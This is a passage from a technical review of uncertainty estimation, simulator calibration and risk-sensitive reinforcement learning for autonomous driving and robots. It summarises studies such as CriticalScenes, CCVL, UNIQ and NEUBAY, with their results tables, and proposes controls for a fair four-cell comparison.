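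In a simpler task, the agent repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data that fitted the model's assumptions, but on one real dataset it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Recalibration therefore seems to help when the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. Malik and colleagues add that a badly calibrated model may still work well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

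None of these systems had a policy that received u as an input. The planners used the probabilities to compare actions, so the gains show that accurate probabilities are useful in planning. The supermarket test used new data of a familiar type, from the three months after the training period.

### Adding the missing hazards

Correcting probabilities can't help much if a hazard is absent from the data. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) creates hazards from uneventful recordings. It rebuilds a recorded street as an editable 3D model and sends one of the cars on a collision course with the vehicle that made the recording. A path planner works out how the vehicle could have swerved or braked in time, and a driving system learns to copy that response. The method produced 188 usable scenarios from 53 recorded scenes, with each scenario taking about 20 minutes to process.

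They fine-tuned two camera-based driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then tested them on NeuroNCAP, a set of simulated near-crashes rendered with different software. The table shows collision rates over 2,000 runs per model.

| | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | UniAD before | UniAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal threat | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
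| Stationary obstacle | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Threat from the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Overall | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate nearly halved, to 28.2%. SparseDrive plans by adapting one of 18 stored path shapes, and Theocharous and colleagues had added nine evasive ones. Adding the shapes without further training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from training. They don't report a version trained further on ordinary scenes alone, which would show how much the hazards contributed. They also kept the version with the best closed-loop driving results, and if those results came from NeuroNCAP, 28.2% somewhat understates the collision rate. SparseDrive also matched human drivers less closely in ordinary driving, where the distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's rose from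 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

UniAD's improvement of 1.5 points could easily be chance. Yet UniAD did learn to reproduce the evasive paths. On 20 generated scenarios held out of its training, its average error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. That test compares a planned path with a fixed reference path, whereas in NeuroNCAP each decision changes the car's next observation. SparseDrive's ready-made evasive shapes may explain why it benefited more, but the researchers didn't test this.

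Neither system used reinforcement learning or an uncertainty input, so the result supports the rival explanation strongly but indirectly. Adding hazards to training can prevent many collisions. The tests used threats much like those in the new training scenes, so they don't measure safety in types of scenario still missing from training.

World models have a similar gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that even the dangerous moments in recorded driving nearly always end safely, so a model trained on such recordings learns to predict safe outcomes. The study tested this with 100 dashcam videos of real crashes, giving each model one frame from half a second before impact and the path of the car with the camera. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases. In one example, a van on a collision course disappeared from Vista's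 prediction. A policy trained inside such a model could learn that it is safe to drive towards other vehicles.

A new model trained on both ordinary driving and accident videos simulated a collision in 86% of cases. It also simulated one in 8% of uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the older models. There were only 50 such clips, so 8% is four mistakes. On 100 clips from the ordinary driving dataset nuScenes, no model simulated a collision in more than one clip.

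The accident-trained model is much better at recognising danger, but it isn't a calibrated simulator. Crashes made up about 40% of its training clips before the researchers rebalanced them, a far higher share than on any road. If one clip in 1,000 led to a crash, and the model had the same error rates as in the dashcam tests, only about 1% of the crashes it predicted would happen.

The researchers used the model to choose between two proposed paths, not to train a policy. In 200 difficult scenes where only one path was good, its choices scored 0.783 on a standard driving measure, compared with 0.637 for Vista's and 0.959 for perfect choices. In a small test with a van and a pedestrian dummy, it selected braking at every decision point after the dummy started to cross, while Vista did so at 30% of them.

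### Using uncertainty to choose the training situations

Uncertainty can help find hazards even if the finished policy never receives it. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) train many simulated cars that share one policy network. In each episode, half drive normally, and the others earn extra reward when the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours rises, so they learn to create confusing situations. The uncertainty comes from five dropout passes through the network.

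The policy does not receive this estimate, and once trained it doesn't calculate uncertainty either. Its only extra input is a number indicating its role, which the researchers set to zero (normal driving) in every test. The method therefore changes the training environment and, despite its name, belongs with simulator improvement.

All training used traffic scenes from the Waymo dataset. The table compares the policy with ordinary self-play on new Waymo scenes and on two datasets not used in training. The results are averages over four training runs.

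| | Ordinary self-play | Uncertainty-driven self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: score | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| Waymo: collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan: score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| nuPlan: collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2: score | 78.03% | 82.39% |
| Argoverse 2: collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The scores rose on both new datasets, but collisions barely changed there and increased on Waymo. Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision. If both figures are shares of the same runs, that definition can't be literal, because a score of 99.12% would allow collisions in fewer than 1% of them. The most cautious interpretation is that the policy reached more goals in unfamiliar places without becoming safer.

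Among the tenth of cars with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% among the tenth with the highest. These results come from familiar Waymo traffic, so they don't establish that the estimate would rise for a new hazard. Still, the estimate tracks failure closely enough to be a good candidate for a policy input, which the study didn't test. Adding dropout to produce the estimate lowered ordinary self-play's Waymo score from 99.29% to 98.50%, and only the confusing neighbours more than made up for the loss.

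In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) look for training situations at the edge of what a policy can handle. After ordinary training, they record 1,000 runs and draw two boundaries around the situations that seem safe, one strict and one generous. It is uncertain whether situations between the boundaries are safe, so they continue training the policy from starting points that lead to them.

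The boundaries come with limits on how often the policy will break a safety rule. If k of N recorded runs break it, and m adjustable numbers define the boundary, the limit is

(k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 50 violations in 1,000 runs, ten adjustable numbers and a δ of 0.001, the limit is 8.8%, compared with an observed rate of 5%.

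For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the further training narrowed the estimated range for the violation rate from 11–41% to 9–18%. The same amount of extra ordinary training gave a range of 20–45%. For a pole balanced on a cart, the further training narrowed the range from 21–48% to 10–15%. The policy doesn't receive a risk estimate in this method either, and the guarantee assumes that the recorded runs represent those in deployment, which isn't true of a held-out scenario.

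### What calibration cannot do

A simulator can match the real frequency of each hazard its developer checks and still get rare combinations wrong. Suppose that in 10,000 real crossings, a parked lorry blocks the view in 200 and a car is speeding in 100. A simulator that places lorries and speeding cars independently will match both counts and produce about two crossings with both. But if the lorries park outside a depot on a fast road, the real number might be 50. The most dangerous combination would then be 25 times too rare in training.

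A developer may also have too little data to set the frequency of a rare hazard in the simulator. If 3,000 recorded crossings include no speeding car, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. Suppose that every speeding car causes a crash if the policy goes, and that a crash counts 1,000 times as much as a success. By the formula from the earlier junction example, slowing down is then worthwhile whenever the rate is above 0.04%. The true rate could be on either side of that threshold, so the developer can't tell from the recordings which behaviour to train in the simulator.

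Calibration can also depend on the policy that produced the data. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model predicts a policy's average return correctly. The earlier model, which rates all 1,000 crossings as 99% safe, including the ten with a speeding car, correctly predicts ten collisions for a policy that always goes. But a policy that waits for just the ten speeding cars would have none, and the model predicts 9.9. A planner using this model would estimate almost no benefit from the best available policy.

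Even a perfect simulator doesn't give the policy any more information to act on, as in the junction example. The robot's single shove at the puck still has to suit every friction value that the robot can't rule out. If the policy's observations are the same in dangerous and safe situations, it needs another source of information, such as a sensor check, a memory of earlier events or an estimate of friction.

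### Using both together

A policy conditioned on uncertainty learns from the simulator what high uncertainty leads to, so conditioning the policy and improving the simulator can reinforce each other. None of the studies in this section trains a conditioned policy in an improved simulator, so the combined effect is unmeasured, although some of the practical difficulties are predictable.

Adding hazards to training changes how much risk each value of u indicates, unless the developer corrects for it. In the junction example, a hazard follows a high warning in 20% of episodes and a low one in 0.1%. If the developer makes hazardous episodes 20 times as common relative to safe ones, so that the policy trains on enough of them, these rates rise to 83% and 1.96%. With a crash penalty of 20, going is worthwhile only when the hazard rate is below 1.9%, so the policy now slows even when the warning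 is low, and its success rate falls from 95.9% to 60%. Giving each hazardous episode a twentieth of its normal weight in training restores the original balance between hazardous and safe episodes.

The estimate must also rise in simulation for the same reasons as on the road. In the scenes that Theocharous and colleagues build, a car moved to a new position can look misshapen if it shows a side that the original cameras barely captured. They repair the images and discard the worst, but an ensemble's u might still rise because of small flaws in the one car about to cause a crash. A policy would then learn to treat high u as a sign of danger, and would lose that cue on a real road, where dangerous cars look like any others. One check is to move cars in the same way along harmless paths and see whether u rises just as much.

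Some of the added hazards also have to be left out of the ensemble's training data, because its networks' predictions come to agree on whatever they train on. For example, the developer could include animals and fallen loads only in the policy's training data, mixed with harmless oddities at realistic rates. A fair test would use a hazard missing from both datasets, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

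## How caution trades against success

A policy can avoid every collision by never moving, so safety figures mean little without a measure of how much caution reduced performance. Caution usually leads to unfinished tasks or longer journeys, as it did for the truck in Hoel and colleagues' study.

A policy with a fixed level of caution applies it everywhere, although most situations don't require it. If the policy isn't cautious enough, it pulls out in front of the rare speeding car. A policy that is too cautious also waits for cars that pose no danger, and may run out of time.

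### The failure–success frontier

A method's *frontier* is the highest success rate its policies can reach at each rate of catastrophic failure. Making a policy more cautious usually moves it along the frontier, so it fails less often but also succeeds less often. One method is better than another only if it raises the frontier, so that the policy succeeds more often at the same failure rate.

Moving along the trade-off between caution and success requires no skill. In the earlier junction example, a developer could make the car slow down in a randomly chosen share of episodes.

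| When the car slows | Success rate | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 97.9% | 2.09% |
| In a random 10% of episodes | 94.1% | 1.88% |
| In a random 50% of episodes | 79.0% | 1.05% |
| Always | 60.0% | 0% |
| In the 10% of episodes with a high warning | 95.9% | 0.09% |

Slowing in the 10% of episodes with a high warning removes 96% of the crashes, whereas slowing in a random 10% removes only a tenth of them and lowers the success rate more. Without the warning, the car would have to slow in about 96% of episodes to reach a crash rate of 0.09%, and its success rate would be only 62%.

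A fall in collisions is weak evidence that an uncertainty input helps if the success rate falls too, because a higher crash penalty might have had the same effect on the unconditioned policy. The policies are easier to compare when one is better on both measures. In Grabowsky and colleagues' mixture of faults, the conditioned policy completed fewer episodes and collided more often, so it was worse however much weight we give to safety.

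The trade-off between caution and success can also differ between familiar traffic and a held-out scenario, because an uncertainty estimate that works well in one may stay low in the other.

### A caution setting as an input

Developers may not know in advance how much caution they will want, and training a separate policy for each level takes a lot of compute. A *risk-conditioned* policy, π(a|o,β), takes the level of caution β as an input, so an operator can change that level without retraining.

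One common scale for β is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst share β of episodes. Suppose that in 95 of 100 episodes, going at a junction gives a return of 1, and in the other five it gives −5, while waiting always gives 0.6. When β is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Going averages 0.70, so the car goes. When β is 0.25, only the worst 25 episodes count. Five of them return −5 and 20 return 1, so the average is −0.2 and the car waits. The choice changes at β = 0.75.

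Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot in this way. Its value network learned the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. Each training episode used a random β, which was given to both the value network and the policy. The robot had to follow waypoints without hitting obstacles, using a sensor that either covered only the area ahead ("narrow") or was missing 90% of its readings ("sparse").

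The table shows results averaged over 500 episodes in 50 new environments, which come from the same generator as the training environments. The baseline, SAC, isn't risk-averse.

| | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: reward | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| β = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
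| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

With the sparse sensor, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 nearly halved the collisions without reducing the reward. Lowering it further to 0.25 prevented more collisions but reduced the reward. With the narrow sensor, the extra caution of going from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced the reward by 47 points and didn't clearly prevent any collisions.

The policy had fewer collisions than SAC even at β = 1, where it isn't averse to risk, so caution doesn't explain all of the improvement. Learning the distribution of returns probably helped by itself. Choi and colleagues also tested a policy that received the size of the collision penalty as an input, but with the narrow sensor, doubling the penalty left collisions at about 1.6 per episode. All four rows for β come from one trained policy, so their ranking might change with another training run.

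A real robot then ran the policies along a 54-metre office course, once in each direction. It had no collisions at β = 0.25 and five with SAC, and its times with the two were similar.

### What a caution setting cannot detect

β isn't an uncertainty estimate. Its value is the same whether the road is empty or a horse is standing in it, because somebody chose it before the episode began. It expresses how much bad outcomes matter, whereas u is supposed to indicate how poorly the policy or its models understand the current situation. An engineer, a fleet operator or a regulator could reasonably set β, but u has to come from measurement. A policy could also receive both, as π(a|o,u,β). The operator would then use β to choose a point on the frontier, and a good u would move the frontier itself.

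A low β gives some protection against errors in the simulator, and Choi and colleagues mention this as a reason to use measures like CVaR. In the example above, going had a CVaR of −0.2 at β = 0.25. That equals its ordinary average if crashes were four times as common, at 20% instead of 5%. In general, CVaR is the worst average that could result if any outcome became up to 1/β times as likely. A developer who suspects that the simulator makes hazards four times too rare could therefore train with β = 0.25.

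But if a hazard never occurs in training, the learned distribution may assign zero probability to the returns it would cause. Multiplying that probability by four leaves it at zero, so the policy may act without caution in that scenario at every β.

### Letting experience set the caution

The agent's own experience can also set the level of caution. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) describes CCVL, an algorithm that learns from recorded data. Its value function Q(s,a,δ) gives the highest lower bound on the true value of action a in state s that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Raising δ makes the estimate more optimistic but less certain to hold.

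For each recorded transition, training moves Q(s,a,δ) towards

max over δ₁, δ₂ ≤ δ of [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,δ₂) − α√(log(1/δ₁)/n(s,a))]

where n(s,a) is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state and α sets the scale of the penalty. The penalty is larger for rare actions and for small values of δ. The maximum ensures that the estimate never falls as δ rises.

Suppose that α is 1 and that, before the penalty, a familiar action seen 100 times has a value of 1.0 and a rare action seen four times has a value of 1.5. At δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.17 and 0.87, so the familiar action has the higher penalised value, 0.83 compared with 0.63. At δ = 0.5, the penalties fall to 0.08 and 0.42, and the rare action has the higher value, 1.08 compared with 0.92. *MOPO* fixes its penalty during training, whereas CCVL allows δ to be chosen when the agent acts.

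To choose δ, the agent checks how well each level has predicted the history so far. It calculates

E(δ) = Σ [Q(s,a,δ) − r − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,δ)]²

over all the steps it has taken, then draws δ at random, favouring levels with a small error. (The formula in the paper favours large errors, apparently because a minus sign is missing.) This resembles the way APE-V reweights its value functions, except that here each candidate is a degree of pessimism.

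Hong and colleagues first tested CCVL on a grid with lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time in the recorded data but only 15% of the time in the test. This lower rate made a short path past the lava worthwhile. CQL, a standard conservative algorithm, kept to the long path when its penalty was high. CCVL became less cautious over ten attempts and switched to the short path.

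The method was also tested on 17 Atari games, using recordings of a DQN agent learning to play. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a fully trained DQN.

| Recorded data | CQL | CCVL with δ fixed | Adaptive ordinary ensemble | CCVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 56.9 | 56.2 | 15.2 | 59.1 |
| Random 5% | 105.7 | 105.9 | 57.2 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 65.8 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 77.8 |

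On the two random samples, CCVL's lead over CQL and over its own fixed version could be due to chance. Adjusting δ clearly helped on the first 10% of the recordings, made while DQN still played badly. But an ordinary ensemble that adapted in the same way did almost as well, and REM, an older method that doesn't adapt, also came close with 73.8. These recordings may simply suit less conservative methods.

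Neither experiment introduced a new danger. The grid became safer between training and testing, and the agent could try again after falling into lava. Learning to be less cautious is riskier when hazards are rare. If one crossing in 1,000 contains a hazard, a car has a 61% chance of completing 500 crossings without encountering one. Its cautious estimates would look too low after every one of those crossings, so it might raise δ before the first hazard appeared.

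### Caution that varies with the state

Another option is to vary caution from one state to the next, as Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, proposes. UNIQ builds on IQL, a method that learns the value of a state from the recorded actions there. A setting τ controls how optimistic that value is. At 0.5 it is the average over the recorded actions, and near 1 it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, but UNIQ calculates

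τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(c(u(s) − 1)))

where c sets how sharply τ responds to uncertainty. The estimate u(s) is the disagreement among several value networks divided by a typical large prediction error on data kept out of training. If τ can range from 0.6 to 0.9 and c is 5, then τ is 0.88 in a well-covered state with u = 0.5 and 0.60 in a poorly covered one with u = 2. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from the value of the next state.

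The policy doesn't receive u, so UNIQ changes only how the policy trains. On nine standard datasets of simulated robots, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for published IQL results and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses much more memory.

Upadhyay's further tests show why one fixed degree of conservatism fails. Raising κ from 0 to 1 increased the score for a hopping robot from 45.4 to 54.9 on one dataset but reduced it from 58.1 to 13.7 on another. Upadhyay therefore chose κ separately for each dataset, so the method still needs tuning by hand.

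The same tests suggest that a well-chosen constant τ may work as well as one that varies. The full method averaged 59.4 over four datasets, and a version with a single network in place of the ensemble averaged 59.1. With only one network there was no disagreement to measure, so u was always zero and τ was the same in every state. Fixing τ at 0.9 lowered the average to 49.1. These figures come from one training run each, and scores vary a great deal between runs. The full method scored 59.3 on the second hopping dataset here but 101.6 in the main results.

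A method can also be too cautious because of how it combines its estimates. In the earlier example, a method that takes the lowest rating for each action would rate both moves at 2 and staying at 3, so the agent would stand still. Yet each value function rates one move at 10 and the other at 2, so an agent that picks between the moves at random can expect 6 under either function.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) avoids this mistake by judging a whole policy against each plausible set of values. One version considers every mixture of the ensemble's predictions. Another fits an ellipsoid around 90% of them, which leaves out extreme predictions. Chenreddy and Delage compared these versions with SAC-N, which takes the lowest prediction for each action. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for a reference policy.

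| | SAC-N | Ellipsoid around 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, smallest dataset | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, largest dataset | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 104 |

The gains were large when data were scarce and small when they were plentiful. Chenreddy and Delage also varied how cautious the data-collecting policy was, because a cautious policy rarely tries risky actions and so leaves their outcomes unknown. The ellipsoid version's average scores were nearly the same whether cautious or bold policies collected the data. They report returns but not failure rates, so we can't tell whether the less pessimistic policies failed more often.

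### The case against conservatism

A conservative agent may never discover that an unfamiliar action is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers. The agent can pull either lever 100 times. The first lever gives a reward of 1 half the time. The recorded data contain no pulls of the second, so an ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second lever as for the first.

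If the uncertainty penalty is large enough, the agent always pulls the first lever, however good the second one is. An agent with memory and no penalty learns to try the second lever briefly and then keep whichever seems better. Suppose it tries the second lever ten times and then chooses correctly. If that lever pays 10% of the time, the agent averages 0.46 per pull, which is 0.04 less than the 0.50 it would get by always pulling the first lever. If the second lever pays 90% of the time, the agent averages 0.90, which is 0.40 more.

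Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to harder tasks. It trains 100 world models and picks one at random for each imagined episode. A policy with memory learns to maximise its average return over all the models, without an uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY uses disagreement among the models only to stop an imagined episode, when that disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data.

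Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 standard datasets and grouped them by how good the recorded behaviour was and how much of the task it covered.

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This fits the bandit example, because an agent can gain more by departing from poor behaviour than from good behaviour. NEUBAY set records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But its average score was lower than that of the best conservative method in each of the four groups of tasks. For example, it scored 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL walking robots and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes.

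A more direct test added the uncertainty penalty back to NEUBAY and kept the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The table gives average scores for different penalty strengths λ.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties clearly reduced the average scores, while weak ones made little difference on the first group. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. As with UNIQ, no single penalty strength was best everywhere.

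Adapting during the episode also helps less consistently than the bandit suggests. Without memory, NEUBAY scored lower than the full version on the D4RL robots (75.8) but slightly higher on the NeoRL robots (66.8). Memory made a large difference only in the mazes, where removing it reduced the average score over four tasks from 43.2 to 1.3.

### When exploring can be fatal

In the bandit, exploration carries little risk because a bad pull loses at most one reward. Suppose instead that the second lever has a 60% chance of giving a reward on every pull and a 40% chance of destroying the agent on the first pull. On average, always pulling the first lever earns 50 and switching to the second earns 0.6 × 100 = 60, so an agent that maximises expected return switches and is destroyed in 40% of episodes.

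A penalty above 25 for destruction would correct this by making the agent prefer the first lever. But the penalty needed depends on the 40% chance of destruction, which is a guess about something absent from the data. If the agent's models put that chance at 5%, the penalty would have to be above 900. The safety of an agent that maximises expected return therefore depends on how accurate its estimates are for situations it has never met, and those are its least reliable estimates. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

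Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, an agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing has an upper limit but no lower one, so a single mistake can outweigh any number of successes. Similar inputs have similar rewards, so evidence about one input also applies to those near it. The algorithm chooses a trusted region of inputs and never commits outside this region or where the evidence already shows that committing is harmful.

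The agent's total shortfall against the best possible choices provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Caution therefore doesn't have to leave the agent stuck for ever. The proof assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, which a held-out scenario violates. It also assumes that abstaining is always harmless, but stopping a car can cause harm.

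### Caution that emerges from uncertain rewards

Most cautious methods rely on a designer to specify the safe action or set the size of the penalty. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid specifying a safe action. Their agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among 11 actions. Ten are labels, which earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh amounts to asking for help and always earns 0.25. The agent isn't told what any action means.

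After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothes. An agent that uses a single network to predict rewards asks for help less than 2% of the time, because the network usually predicts a good reward for at least one label. The researchers instead trained an ensemble of reward models and used an algorithm called *k-of-N*. It repeatedly samples N models, finds the k models under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average reward under those k. With k = N the agent maximises average reward, and with k = 1 and a large N it optimises for nearly the worst case.

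With k = 1 and N = 20, when the algorithm considered each picture separately, the agent asked for help with 89% of pictures of clothes and 68% of pictures of letters. The letters it tried to label mostly resembled digits, such as "o" and "s". On new digits, it asked for help only 2% of the time and its accuracy stayed at 96% or higher. Extra caution in unfamiliar situations therefore had almost no effect on performance in familiar ones, which is necessary for improving the trade-off between caution and success.

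The agent asks for help because all the models have learned that the eleventh action earns 0.25 regardless of the picture, but their predictions of the labels differ. This behaviour depends on having enough data. With only 1% of the training digits and some noise in the rewards, the models hadn't learned that help was reliable, and lowering k didn't make the agent more cautious. The agent also became less cautious when the algorithm planned for all the clothes at once, and it asked for help with 29% of them.

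For large N, *k-of-N* approximates CVaR at β = k/N, but over the worst reward models instead of the worst episodes. For Choi and colleagues' robot, the worst cases are outcomes that occurred in training. An ensemble can also include models that predict harm from something that never occurred in training, because its members extrapolate differently.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this in a simple driving game with something close to a held-out hazard. The car earns a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space of ditch it drives over, and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test. Agents that maximised average reward almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Some of their reward models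 had generalised from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road.

However, unlike a real car, the cautious agents had an exact model of how the car and the obstacles would move in the new game, and a new policy computed for that game before driving. Only the rewards were uncertain. The algorithm also stored a separate decision for every possible state, which is feasible on a five-column grid but not on a road. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the approach to unfamiliar states where the agent may never obtain an accurate estimate of the reward.

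## What a fair test must measure and control

None of the studies so far trains all four policies in the four-cell comparison (with and without the uncertainty input, each with and without the calibrated simulator). Most compare two policies in one simulator, and several change something besides the uncertainty input.

### What the four cells would show

In the invented figures given at the start, policy A (neither method) has 20 collisions per 100 held-out episodes, B (the input alone) has 12, C (calibration alone) has 10, and D (both) has 9. We can make five comparisons from these figures.

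| Comparison | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | Does the input help in the ordinary simulator? | 8 |
| C − D | Does it still help in the calibrated simulator? | 1 |
| A − C | Does calibration help by itself? | 10 |
| B − C | Which method works better alone? | 2, in favour of calibration |
| (A − B) − (C − D) | Does calibration reduce the benefit of the input? | 7 |

The second row matters most to a developer who already has a good simulator. The last row is the *interaction*. A positive value means the two methods prevent some of the same collisions, a value near zero means their combined benefit is about the sum of their separate benefits, and a negative value means each makes the other more useful.

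The interaction can depend on whether the researchers compare numbers or percentages of collisions. If D had 2 collisions, the interaction would be zero when measured in numbers, but the input would prevent 40% of the collisions in the ordinary simulator and 80% in the calibrated one. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and for safety the number of collisions is probably the better choice.

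Calibration may also change the uncertainty estimate u. If each simulator supplies the training data for its own ensemble, B and D receive different estimates, and the interaction combines the effects of a better simulator and a better ensemble. Using one ensemble for both avoids this. Each cell also needs policies trained with several crash penalties, so that the comparison covers the frontier between failure and success, not just one level of caution.

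### Controls for the input

If B has fewer collisions than A, the information in u may not be the reason. Five extra policies can test other explanations, and a sixth helps explain a failure.

| Extra policy | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Equal size, no uncertainty input | B did better because its network was larger |
| A constant in place of u | B did better because an extra input changed how training went |
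| The values of u from another episode | Any number that varied in the same way would have helped |
| Memory, no uncertainty input | B only needed a record of past observations |
| A threshold rule using the same u | The estimate was useful, but the policy didn't need to learn a response |
| An exact signal in place of u | B failed because the estimate was poor |

When u is a single number, the constant-input policy is the same size as B, so it can serve as both of the first two controls. A belief may need an extra network. If it does, the unconditioned policy should get an extra network of the same size and as much tuning.

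*Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the constant control to a rule for switching between two policies, replacing the rule's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty with a constant set at half its maximum. The real estimate gave a higher average score on five of six datasets, including 105.4 against 80.9 for a walking robot. But with five runs per version, the error ranges overlapped on most datasets.

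The shuffled control gives each episode the sequence of u from another episode. This keeps the range and timing of the values but breaks their connection with the scene. Because ensemble disagreement can rise late in any episode, each value should come from the same moment in the other episode. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) uses a similar swap in models of human choices, pairing one participant's choices with another's rewards.

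Setting u to zero is a poor substitute, because the policy may treat zero as a sign that it is safe to go. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that zero is an arbitrary value for signals inside language models and can push a network far outside its usual range, while a value from another input is less disruptive.

Researchers can measure how much the information in the uncertainty estimate u helps by swapping its values between episodes during both training and testing. Swapping them only during testing shows whether the trained policy responds to u at all, but it can exaggerate how much the information helps, because the policy has learned to rely on an estimate that is suddenly wrong. A narrower test swaps values only between episodes with the same held-out hazard, which keeps u generally high but scrambles its details. If collisions don't increase, the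 policy is probably using u only as a general warning.

A fair test of the threshold rule adjusts the threshold until the rule and B have the same success rate in familiar traffic, then compares them in the held-out scenarios. The exact signal is easy to provide because the simulator contains the hazard and can flag it. If that signal doesn't help, a better ensemble won't either, and the problem lies in the training or in what the policy can do about the hazard.

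Four cells and six controls make ten kinds of policy. Training each kind ten times at each of three crash penalties gives 300 trained policies, which is realistic for a simple junction but not for a large camera-based system. With a smaller budget, the best controls to keep are the shuffled input, because that policy has the same size and number of inputs as B, and the threshold rule, because it needs no retraining.

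### Keeping the hazard out of every stage

A hazard isn't held out if it appears anywhere in development. If speeding cars are the held-out hazard, training the ensemble on them may make u look less useful than it is, and using them to choose the threshold would make the trigger look too good. The same applies to using them to recalibrate u or to choose which saved version of a policy to test.

One solution is to divide whole types of hazard into three groups, one for training the policy, one for setting thresholds and one for the final test. As before, the ensemble would train on only some of the training group and none of the final test group. A pretrained image encoder complicates this, because it may already have learned from pictures of a hazard in the final test, such as horses.

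Links between scenarios can also undermine the separation. *ForeSay* (2026), a study of robots that place objects, kept 15 development layouts apart from 88 test layouts, but 35 of the test layouts came from the same recorded demonstrations as a development layout. In driving, two near-crashes rebuilt from one recorded street would be linked in the same way.

The test should also measure performance under mild and severe changes separately. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) trained agents in simulators with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then tested them at 1.0, which required interpolation, and at 2.0, which required extrapolation. An average over the two could hide a failure at 2.0.

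Changing several things at once makes a result hard to interpret. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested world models in unfamiliar rooms that differed in both position and layout, then added tests that changed only the position or only the layout. If a horse appears on an unfamiliar road in fog, u may be high because of the fog. Each held-out episode should therefore have a matching episode with the same road and weather but no horse. These matching episodes can also be used to measure how often the policy slows for no reason, as can episodes with harmless oddities, such as a canoe on a car roof.

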